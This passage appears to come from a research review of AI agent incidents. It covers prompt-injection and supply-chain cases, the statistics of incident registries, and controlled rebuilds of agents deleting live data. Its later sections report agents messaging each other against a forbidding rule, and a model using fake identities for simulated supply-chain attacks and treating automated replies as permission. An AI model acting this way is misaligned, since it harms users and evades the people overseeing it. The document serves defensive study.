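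Google's accounts differ on how much AI mattered here. According to the case study, the malware stole the employee's GitHub token and used the AI tool to "attempt" a search. The case study describes the later intrusion without mentioning AI. But according to the same report's summary, language models automated both the theft of credentials and the move to full control of the cloud. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also describes the AI tool as helping the malware locate and steal tokens. The case study is the better source because it follows the attack stage by stage, and Wiz's figures agree with it.

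### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In *Post-mortem*, written for the project, Rizwan (2026) reports that an attacker used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 on npm on 17 February 2026. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's emails. According to *MAL-2026-1380*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, the version was otherwise identical to the previous release.

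The altered version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads. It also quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This is independent evidence that the added step worked on real computers, which the download count alone could not show because automated systems also download packages.

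The documented harm is that the attacker installed OpenClaw, a powerful agent, on other people's machines without their consent. In an excerpt quoted by skybrian (2026), Cline correctly says that "no malicious code was delivered", because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OpenClaw can do little until somebody connects it to accounts and gives it a task, so an installation is not evidence that any data left the machine.

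The attacker may have hijacked an AI agent inside the Cline project at an earlier stage, but did not take over the Cline agents that people were using. In December 2025 Cline began using an AI system to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan found this system vulnerable to prompt injection, and Cline's post-mortem also discusses it. The vulnerability may explain how the credential was stolen. Establishing that an attacker used this route would require logs showing a planted instruction and the agent's response to it.

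### Skills for OpenClaw

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are downloadable instructions that may also contain code. A malicious skill could direct the agent to hand over its owner's data. Oso, a company that sells agent-security products, warns in its list *AI Agents Gone Rogue* that nobody moderated these skills and that attackers could use a compromised OpenClaw to read private messages and credentials. The entry doesn't name a malicious skill, say how many times one was installed or identify a victim.

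Even a reliable count of malicious skills would not show how many agents were hijacked, because some people download a skill and never use it, and an agent may ignore a harmful instruction. The skill's code may also steal data without any help from the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of published attacks on agents, therefore counts attacks that depend on the agent following instructions separately from those that depend on running code, even if both arrive in the same file.

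Oso reports financial losses connected with OpenClaw, but they came from a much older kind of crime that deceived people rather than agents. When the project changed its name, attackers took over its social media accounts and promoted fake cryptocurrency tokens.

### EchoLeak

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. The victim had to ask Copilot for something, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but did not have to click on anything in the email.

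People often call EchoLeak a real-world exploit. This is accurate in that companies were using the product every day, but it could mislead readers into thinking that an attacker stole a customer's data. No victim has been documented, though there may have been one. Microsoft would be best placed to check, since it runs the service and could search its records for similar emails.

### Advisories, demonstrations and attacks

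EchoLeak, the Amazon Q attack and the Nx attack all have CVE numbers. *CVE-2025-10894*, the Nx entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes stolen credentials and rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10. A CVE number helps people identify the affected software, but it may refer to a flaw that nobody exploited, an attack that failed or a mass theft.

| Case | Attack on real users | Agent received the attacker's instructions | Documented harm |
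|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None documented | Yes, in a demonstration | None |
| Amazon Q | Yes | No | None |
| Nx | Yes | Yes, on some victims' computers | Exposed secrets and private code, and destroyed systems at one company |
| Cline | Yes | Possibly, inside the Cline project | Unwanted software |

A vulnerability advisory is good evidence that a flaw existed, because the product's maker usually has to admit it. But the maker may not know whether attackers found the flaw first. In October 2025, for example, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to posts by the research blog Embrace The Red about prompt injection in two of its products. It acknowledged that the assistant could run some commands without asking for confirmation, but noted that the user first had to open a chat and access a malicious file. Unlike the July bulletin about the same assistant, it does not describe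 an attacker.

A demonstration proves that an attack works, but it cannot show how often attackers would meet the researchers' conditions. Oso describes a demonstration in which researchers made a coding agent from the data company Snowflake run malicious commands, and puts the success rate at about 50%. Snowflake fixed the flaw 23 days after the researchers reported it.

An incident counts as an attack only if somebody targeted people without their consent. The altered Amazon Q extension meets this condition, although it harmed nobody. EchoLeak's mechanism worked, but it was a demonstration and so does not qualify. Attacks may therefore be weaker evidence than demonstrations of what agents can do, but better evidence of what attackers want.

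Retellings can make it unclear whether a theft took place. One of Oso's entries says that "attackers exploited" ServiceNow's AI agents and lists leaked company data as the impact. A reader could easily count this as a theft, but the entry names no attacker or victim.

### Why there are few recorded losses

Truong-Le and colleagues identified 284 distinct methods of attacking agents in sources published up to July 2026. Many of these methods had only been tested by researchers. Recorded losses are much rarer. Only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue involved actual harm.

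Attackers may have easier methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and altered software to sophisticated attacks on AI models. Similarly, based on its investigations, Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

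The research that Pustozerova and colleagues cite dates from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies used agents. It also concerns attacks tailored to a particular model, whereas adding a sentence to an email takes almost no effort. A success rate of 50%, as in the Snowflake demonstration, would be high for phishing emails. The stronger version of the argument is that attackers do not know which agent a victim has or what it can reach. The Nx attackers had this problem. Half of their victims had no suitable AI tool, while the ordinary part of the malware worked on all of them.

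Attackers have also targeted AI software without using agents. In March 2026 someone published altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Oso lists this case under "weaponized agents", but the theft it describes involved no agent.

Another possibility is that **victims cannot detect hijackings**. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority had not known about it, even though their secrets had been on a public website. A hijacked agent that sends a file through its usual email account would be harder to notice. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an attacker can plant an instruction long before the agent acts on it, for example by storing it in the agent's memory. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, so a company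 might delete the record of the planted text before it discovers the theft.

This explanation has limits, because people eventually notice missing money or published data even if they missed the theft itself. But the owners might then blame a stolen password, and the case would enter the records as an ordinary breach.

The third explanation is that **organisations know about hijackings and do not report them**. Victims gain little by reporting an attack, unlike researchers, who gain recognition by publishing a demonstration. AWS published its bulletin on the Amazon Q attack on 23 July, six days after releasing the altered version and hours after 404 Media's article. According to SC Media, AWS first wrote that somebody had "attempted" a change, although the change had already reached users. McLaughlin, writing in The Information, concludes that AWS failed the attacker's test of its openness.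 But AWS had no losses to conceal, so the case shows reluctance to publicise an embarrassing failure, not that victims are hiding thefts.

The explanation that attackers had cheaper methods best fits what they did in the known cases, but it cannot account for cases that nobody has found. The three explanations may all be partly true. Researchers may also find many of the flaws first, so that companies repair them before criminals can use them.

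### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could run decoy agents with realistic inboxes and worthless data, and count how many planted instructions arrived. If criminals sent the decoys plenty of ordinary phishing but few instructions meant for an agent, that would suggest they prefer easier methods. Frequent attempts would suggest that the missing cases are going undetected or unreported. The decoys would have to resemble agents that attackers consider worth robbing, because otherwise a low count would be weak evidence of what attackers prefer.

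AI companies could also search customers' transcripts for agents that followed instructions from a stranger, then ask the agents' owners what they knew. Anthropic and OpenAI searched the records of their own tests and found intrusions that the affected organisations had missed. Customers' transcripts contain private data, so searching them would need consent or strict limits on who could read the results. If most owners had noticed nothing, detection would be the main problem.

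To test for under-reporting, someone would need access to the confidential records of insurers, regulators and incident response firms. Hijackings in those records that never became public would be direct evidence of under-reporting. Mandiant withholds the name of the company that lost its servers after the Nx attack, and the public knows about that case only because Google chose to describe it.

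The Nx attack comes closest to such a test, because the malware gave the public folders a recognisable name, which let outsiders count victims whether or not the victims had noticed the theft. Wiz's experience is therefore strong evidence that organisations miss credential theft, although Wiz chose which organisations to contact. It is weaker evidence about hijacked agents, because the agents took little of what the victims lost.

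## What incident registries count

Readers need to know how events get into the Agent Incident Registry to interpret the small number of harmful cases among its disclosures and demonstrations. The same applies to other published totals, which range from 44 agent incidents in one collection to about 19,500 AI incidents and hazards in another.

### How events enter the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, threat reports, academic papers, news stories and court records. They found 602 candidate records. To identify duplicates, they looked for records that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation or a similar title, and one curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

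Each record must include a web page that the team could open and a word-for-word quotation from it that supports the event. The team set aside 52 leads that had no such page. This rule lets readers check every record, but a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim. For example, the apparently mistaken headline about the deleted Swedish television season could have met this requirement. Kumar and colleagues rate 30 records as medium confidence because those records rely on second-hand reports.

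They sort the records by how each event came to light.

| Class | What it covers | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Attacks, misuse and attempts that somebody observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Accidents and near misses with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Flaws that somebody reported in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Attacks that researchers carried out to show they work | 86 | 3 |

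These differences come largely from how people report events. A researcher who reports a flaw usually has no victim to describe, and an agent that almost deletes a database seldom makes the news. If criminals later exploit a reported flaw and harm someone, the attack can be recorded separately in the "in the wild" class. The 5 harmful cases among 285 therefore show mainly that researchers rarely harm anyone, and are only weak evidence that criminals rarely hijack agents.

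### Why 24% is not an estimate of risk

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system (one that produces text or other content) took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage falls whenever a researcher publishes another demonstration and rises whenever a company discloses that an agent deleted a database, even if agents behave exactly as before. The records are not a random sample of agents or of their flaws, so the percentage does not estimate the chance that an agent does damage or that a flaw in an agent leads to damage.

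The blog Embrace The Red, which publishes research on flaws in AI products, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues do not present 40% as a corrected figure, because leaving out prolific researchers is no more representative than including them.

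The usual margin of error, 20% to 29%, is too narrow because it assumes that every record is independent of the others. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the range widened to between 15% and 38%. Even this range covers only uncertainty within the collection and does not account for incidents that nobody disclosed.

### Why the autonomy figures show no effect of autonomy

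The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The mix of records also changes between levels, so the increase may not mean that agents become more dangerous as they gain freedom.

| Level of autonomy | Records | In the wild or safety failure | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
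| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The two percentages in each row are close because almost all realised harm is in the "in the wild" and "safety failure" classes. Most records about assistants come from researchers who reported flaws or demonstrated attacks, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems come from actual attacks and accidents.

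Within a class, harm does not rise steadily with autonomy. Among safety failures, 16 of 17 records for semi-autonomous agents involved realised harm, compared with 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. Among cases in the wild, the share was lower for semi-autonomous agents (24 of 35) than for fully autonomous ones (17 of 17). Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of classes, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous level to the most. The figure for copilots is especially uncertain because it depends on one or two records in some classes.

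Giving agents more freedom may still cause more accidents, in which case evening out the classes would hide part of the effect. To measure the full effect, researchers would need to compare similar agents with different amounts of freedom and know how many times each one ran.

### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues collected incidents so they could rebuild them. For their project, ROGUE-AI, they used AI agents to search the web in six rounds and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They verified 244 of them against a more detailed source, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's account.

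Of these, 199 were eligible for rebuilding. An incident qualified if an action that the agent chose had caused the harm, and if nobody would have to train a model to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent's owner was malicious. The eligible incidents comprise:

- 72 that caused harm in the wild;
- 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products;
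- 28 from AI companies' own tests;
- 10 attack campaigns against agents, described in threat reports.

Of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The most common cause was the agent acting on the wrong thing, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 cases). In one case, the agent got the unit of a cryptocurrency payment wrong and transferred about $441,000. In another 21 cases, the agent took a drastic step for which a human process would have required confirmation or a limit.

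Researchers have concentrated on prompt injection, which accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild. This is consistent with the shortage of recorded hijackings but does not explain it.

### Whether most harmful incidents have an attacker

The two collections seem to disagree about how often attackers are involved. The registry's records of generative systems that acted themselves include 81 harmful cases, of which 44 were attacks in the wild, 34 were safety failures, and 3 came from disclosures and demonstrations. Excluding those 3, attackers were involved in 56% of the cases. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, attackers were involved in 10 of 72 cases, or 14%.

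One reason is that Wang and colleagues excluded cases with malicious owners, while the registry includes misuse. If a criminal directs a coding agent to steal data, the case can count as an attack in the registry but is not eligible for ROGUE-AI. Wang and colleagues do not report how many such cases they dropped, but it was at most 45, the difference between the 244 verified incidents and the 199 eligible ones.

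This limit sets a maximum on how much the exclusion could explain. If all 45 excluded incidents were cases of misuse that caused real harm, attackers would be involved in 55 of 117 cases, or 47%. If the 10 campaigns from threat reports also caused harm, the figure would be 65 of 127, or 51%.

| Collection | Harmful cases with an attacker | Without an attacker | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
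| ROGUE-AI, as published | 10 | 62 | 14% |
| ROGUE-AI, with all 45 exclusions treated as harmful misuse | 55 | 62 | 47% |
| ROGUE-AI, with the 10 campaigns added as well | 65 | 62 | 51% |
| Registry, generative systems only | 44 | 34 | 56% |
| Registry, with physical machines included | 44 | 77 | 36% |

The exclusion could therefore explain most, but not all, of the gap. Its real effect is probably smaller, because the 45 may also include infrastructure failures and incidents in which the agent made no harmful decision. If only 15 were harmful misuse, attackers would be involved in 25 of 87 cases, or 29%.

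Labelling errors do little to explain why so few of the incidents involved an attacker. Wang and colleagues had another model label the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Even if the original labels missed an attacker in all six of the others, the share with an attacker would rise only to 22%.

The rest of the gap may come from where and when each team searched. Kumar and colleagues included threat reports in their search, which would lead them to more attacks. Their collection also ends on 5 September 2026, before OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about its agents and Australia announced the Medicare breach. Wang and colleagues continued into October and included the Medicare case.

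The share of harmful cases in the registry that involve an attacker also depends on which systems count as agents. The registry contains 44 records of machines that act in the physical world without generative AI, and 43 of these involved realised harm. The paper's totals imply that all 44 are safety failures. Including them raises the number of harmful cases without an attacker from 34 to 77, so cases with an attacker become the minority in this registry too.

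The ROGUE-AI figure indicates that when someone's own agent does damage that becomes public, usually no attacker was involved. It doesn't show that attackers rarely use AI, because the catalogue leaves out cases where criminals and spies run their own agents.

Neither collection measures which kind of incident does more harm. Kumar and colleagues give each campaign one record, however many victims it has. By that rule, the altered Nx packages, which exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, count the same as the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform. Attacks could have far more victims than accidents even if most incidents were accidents.

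### The registry's commercial connection

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they work for a company that sells agent-security products, and that this conflict of interest is relevant to what they collected and how they labelled it. The paper gives their affiliation as Anaconda, but the website for the registry, the *Agent Incident Registry*, carries the name of another company, Enkrypt AI. A company that sells such products benefits if customers think agents are dangerous, whether because of attackers or accidents.

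The published analysis mostly works against that interest. Kumar and colleagues decline to convert their counts into risks or rank vendors, and they publish calculations that weaken their most alarming figure, the 54% for fully autonomous systems. The labels are harder to trust because one curator made or settled all of them, and the second person who checked them could see the curator's choices. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but it does not show whether someone working independently would choose the same labels. The team plans a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they completed the collection.

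The website is less cautious in one place, where it suggests that users could query the registry to support a claim about what causes "most in-the-wild agent incidents". Such a query would describe only the registry's records. The same page gives the reason in a warning to anyone who wants to rank vendors: "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

### Broader databases

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI and invites people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. As in the registry, several reports of one event share an entry. The database's *AI agent systems* lists 34 reports under one incident, GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude Code.

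According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. The roundup places only 11 of them in its group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That group mixes accidents, attempted hijacking and misuse, including an incident involving Summer Yue's inbox, a hidden prompt in a Brazilian labour-court petition and a criminal's extortion attempt. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off.

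Atherton, who edits the database, warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. After noticing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through local news and added a large group of entries from one small country. The database had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, when Atherton was also searching Balkan news sources. The increase from 109 to 148 may therefore reflect his work as much as any change in the world.

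The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. The OECD reports that one copy of the monitor's list contains about 19,500 entries, but these include hazards as well as incidents. One entry, for example, concerns a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse around the world.

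An AI system also summarises the events and explains why each one counts as an incident or a hazard, but its output needs checking. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) correctly classifies the deletion as realised harm, but it lists real estate among the affected industries. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, so the word "rental" may have caused the error. The entry also reports significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the database.

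A much smaller collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. A case need not involve harm, but honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, do not count. Anthropic's published safety reports on its models supplied 21 cases and METR's own tests 18. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes, so the share is poor evidence that its models behave worse than others. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

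Combining collections creates further problems. Pustozerova and colleagues plot agent incidents from an index by Guilherme Jr. alongside the total from the OECD's monitor, and conclude that a large fraction of all AI incidents involve language models and agents. The index is apparently *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which has more than 7,000 entries, about 14 times as many as the registry. The index and the monitor have different rules for what to include, so entries in the index are not necessarily part of the monitor's total, and dividing one number by the other does not give the fraction of AI incidents that involve agents.

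### The missing denominator

A rate of harm needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out, and none of these collections has one. Suppose one coding agent deletes live data in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and another in 20 of 1,000,000. A registry that recorded every deletion would list twice as many for the second agent, although the first is 500 times as likely to delete data in a given task.

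Real registries also miss incidents. The number they record depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = tasks × chance of an incident per task × share of incidents that become public

The count rises if people use agents more, if agents cause incidents more often, or if a larger share of incidents becomes public, so the growth in the ROGUE-AI catalogue is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that eligible incidents without an attacker rose almost sixfold, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. If people gave agents three times as many tasks, and twice as large a share of incidents became public, the count would rise sixfold without agents becoming any less safe.

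Disclosure probably increased. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 28 are not recorded as causing harm in the wild, and most of those 28 come from AI companies' own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI began large searches of their test records in the summer of 2026, so part of the growth may come from companies looking harder and publishing what they found. Wang and colleagues also date each incident by its first report. Still, the growth in accidents is large, and wider use of agents probably caused some of it. The catalogue cannot show how much of the growth came from use, behaviour or disclosure.

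The OECD's monitor measures incidents as a share of all AI news. On the monitor's website, the OECD says this share has fallen, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the same monitor, describes it as stable while the number of incidents rises. Either way, the share measures what journalists write about. If a wave of product launches doubled the amount of AI news, the share could fall even if agents did more damage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly presents its results as patterns of media coverage.

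Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. NASA collects safety reports from people in aviation, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the agency itself says these reports cannot show how often such events happen overall. The reports are still useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought of. The agent registries can do the same, for instance by showing that tests based only on prompt injection would miss accidents like Replit's.

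An AI company could estimate how often its agents delete data that customers wanted to keep. It knows how many tasks its agents carry out, and it could survey a random sample of users whose agents have permission to delete data. The survey would ask whether this had happened to them and how they had found out. Some users would not have noticed a loss, so the company would also need to check a smaller sample of transcripts, with users' consent. The resulting rate would include accidents that never reached the news, and the company could compare the rates for agents that ask for approval and agents that don't.

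## Rebuilding reported incidents under controlled conditions

Even a reliable accident rate would not explain why agents cause accidents. To test an explanation, researchers can build two copies of the situation, remove the suspected cause from one, and run agents many times in both. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University did this for 96 of the incidents in their ROGUE-AI catalogue.

### Turning a report into an experiment

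Wang and colleagues treat a report as a claim that some hazard in an agent's surroundings led it to cause harm. They divide the claim into five parts, which for the Replit deletion are:

- the task, which is to fix a bug in a demonstration application;
- the environment, a software project under a code freeze;
- the hazard, a set of tests that uses the live database;
- the action, running those tests;
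- the harm, the loss of live records.

They then build two offline copies of the situation with invented data. The incident copy contains the hazard, and the matched control has the same task without the hazard, so in the Replit case the control's tests use a temporary database. A model works on the task in each copy, and afterwards a program checks whether the records are still there instead of relying on the agent's own report.

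For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

This is the harm rate with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing situations that happened to differ. Across all the rebuilt incidents, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 without, an effect of about 18 percentage points.

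A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

1. An agent can reach the hazard and cause the harm.
2. No agent can cause the harm in the control, however it behaves.
3. The two copies differ only in the hazard.
4. An agent doing the task in an ordinary way meets the hazard, with no stronger temptation than the report describes.
5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source. Neutral, clearly marked defaults fill any gaps.

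If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates measures the hazard's effect in the rebuild. The last two conditions determine whether the result applies to the original incident.

The controls remove the hazard, so a low harm rate in them mostly confirms that the rebuild works. For example, even a careless agent cannot wipe live records by running tests on a temporary database. The harm rate when the hazard is present is more informative.

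### The Replit rebuild

In the Replit rebuild, a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's notes, its test and live versions share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records.

The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna wiped nothing in 66 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol wiped nothing in three. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of its three sessions, so most of the deletions apparently came from the other two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

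Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, in the rebuilt incident. Neither deleted anything in three sessions, and both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

Fifteen harmless sessions are too few to show that harm is rare. If the true rate of harm were 20%, each session would have an 80% chance of ending safely, and the chance of 15 safe sessions in a row would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. If the true rate were 10%, that chance would be about 21%. The standard 95% upper limit that Wang and colleagues use, the Wilson bound, is z² / (n + z²) when n sessions produce no harm, with z = 1.96. This gives the following limits:

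| Sessions without harm | Highest plausible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 66 | 5.5% |

These limits matter mainly when the hazard is present but no harm occurs, because the controls rule out the harm by design. Luna's 66 sessions are good evidence that it seldom makes this mistake in the rebuild, but three sessions with Codex CLI are weak evidence about that product.

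### What 89% reproduced means

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds of the 96 incidents, since some incidents have more than one version. They ran each of the five models three times in every condition. The table gives the share of incident sessions that ended in harm. Each model's overall rate in the controls was at most 1%.

| Rebuilds | Number | Luna | Sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
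| All | 108 | 18% | 25% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| No attacker | 48 | 20% | 24% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Planted instructions | 43 | 7% | 9% | 0% | 22% | 28% |
| Malicious or altered components | 13 | 49% | 73% | 62% | 62% | 67% |

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilds, counting a rebuild as reproduced if at least one incident session ended in harm. The five current models caused harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The 89% also includes 23 rebuilds in which only older or weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, caused harm, and 16 that produced harm only in later rounds, after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail of the product.

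Repeatedly revising a test until something goes wrong will find more harm than running it once, although here the controls received the same changes. The 89% figure is reasonable evidence that most of the reported failures are possible for some model. The 53% figure is a better guide to current models, but it includes rebuilds in which only one session went wrong.

Newer models may cause harm less often. On 63 of the rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models. The comparison leaves out 30 rebuilds in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

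Files stored in Apple's iCloud can appear on a computer as empty placeholders. Users had reported that Anthropic's agent Cowork copied these placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. When this accident was rebuilt, the two commercial products tested, Codex CLI and Claude Code, made the same mistake in all six of their sessions. Neither product caused harm in nine other rebuilds of destructive actions, including the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions.

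In the rebuilt hijackings, planted instructions caused less harm than ordinary accidents for all five models, though for DeepSeek's model the difference was only one percentage point. Tampered components were much more effective, because an agent that installs one at its user's request follows the attacker's set-up instructions as part of the job. Twelve rebuilds of published prompt injection exploits, including EchoLeak, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This suggests that few hijackings have been recorded partly because current models resist many of the known attacks. But a real attacker could write new instructions, and some of the exploits worked better after Wang and colleagues added missing product details.

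### Warnings that name the hazard

The controls show that removing a hazard prevents the harm, but not why agents failed to avoid it. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the hazard and changed one other element at a time. They tested each model on 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had usually caused harm, so the starting rates of harm, 85% to 98%, are much higher than each model's average.

| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
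|---|---|
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note of the same length as the neutral one that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| User's rule repeated in the request | 67% to 80% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note was that the tests delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions with such notes across its rebuilds. The neutral note had little effect, so the improvement came from the notes' content rather than the interruption. This is good evidence that the agents often failed to connect their actions with what those actions would destroy.

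The warning can only work as a safeguard if somebody already knows about the hazard and writes it. An owner who knew that the tests would wipe the live database could instead separate the tests from the database.

The team also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing the model had read, and let the same model choose again. In 118 sessions, at least one such change removed most of the harm, and 62 of these had several causes, meaning that more than one change had this effect. But in 42 sessions, mostly with Gemini and DeepSeek's model, the agent kept taking the harmful step even with the warning directly in front of it, so ignorance does not explain every case.

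### The first step of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents started to coordinate on a message board before they attacked Hugging Face. The break-in depended on weaknesses in real systems, so an offline test cannot recreate it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only whether agents given impossible tasks would start using a shared board.

Seventy agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. One line of the configuration listed a message board, and no rule forbade messages. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first after 62 seconds. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror. The board was still running, but none of the 70 control agents posted on it. A fairer comparison counts all the agents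 in each run, and the difference between 11 in 70 and 0 in 70 is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003).

The experiment makes it plausible that a blocked task and a visible channel are enough to make some agents ask each other for help. In July, OpenAI's agents went on to share results and divide up the work. The experiment didn't reproduce that cooperation. No agent that held a key ever opened the board, so no agent got an answer. The experiment's board was also easier to find than the one OpenAI's agents had improvised inside a service meant for software packages.

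In another version, a rule forbade agents to message each other, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The rule did not stop most of them, but the result does not show that the rule encouraged them, because this version also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the first.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

On 28 September 2026, AISI published an experiment that tested whether OpenAI's models would attempt supply-chain attacks in a simulation. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI's own agents had attempted one two months earlier, when they tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

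According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The developers and their projects were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

The test conditions made an attack more likely than in ordinary use. AISI tested Astra before its release, with its classifiers switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted methods had apparently already failed when it started. The percentages therefore do not predict how often a customer's agent would attack anyone.

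Unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

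AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one dealing with real people. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rebuilt parts of its own incidents. In its simulated version of a faulty security exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a real system they might have stopped, or they might have called it a simulation too and gone ahead.

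In AISI's October study of its July incident, telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real people did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Researchers put this information in a summary of the model's actions so far. Warnings had reduced harm in the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, but mostly in accidents, where the damage was a side effect of the task. In AISI's case, the model chose to attack as a way of completing the task, so avoiding the harm meant giving up that plan.

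### Missing details, short sessions and AI builders

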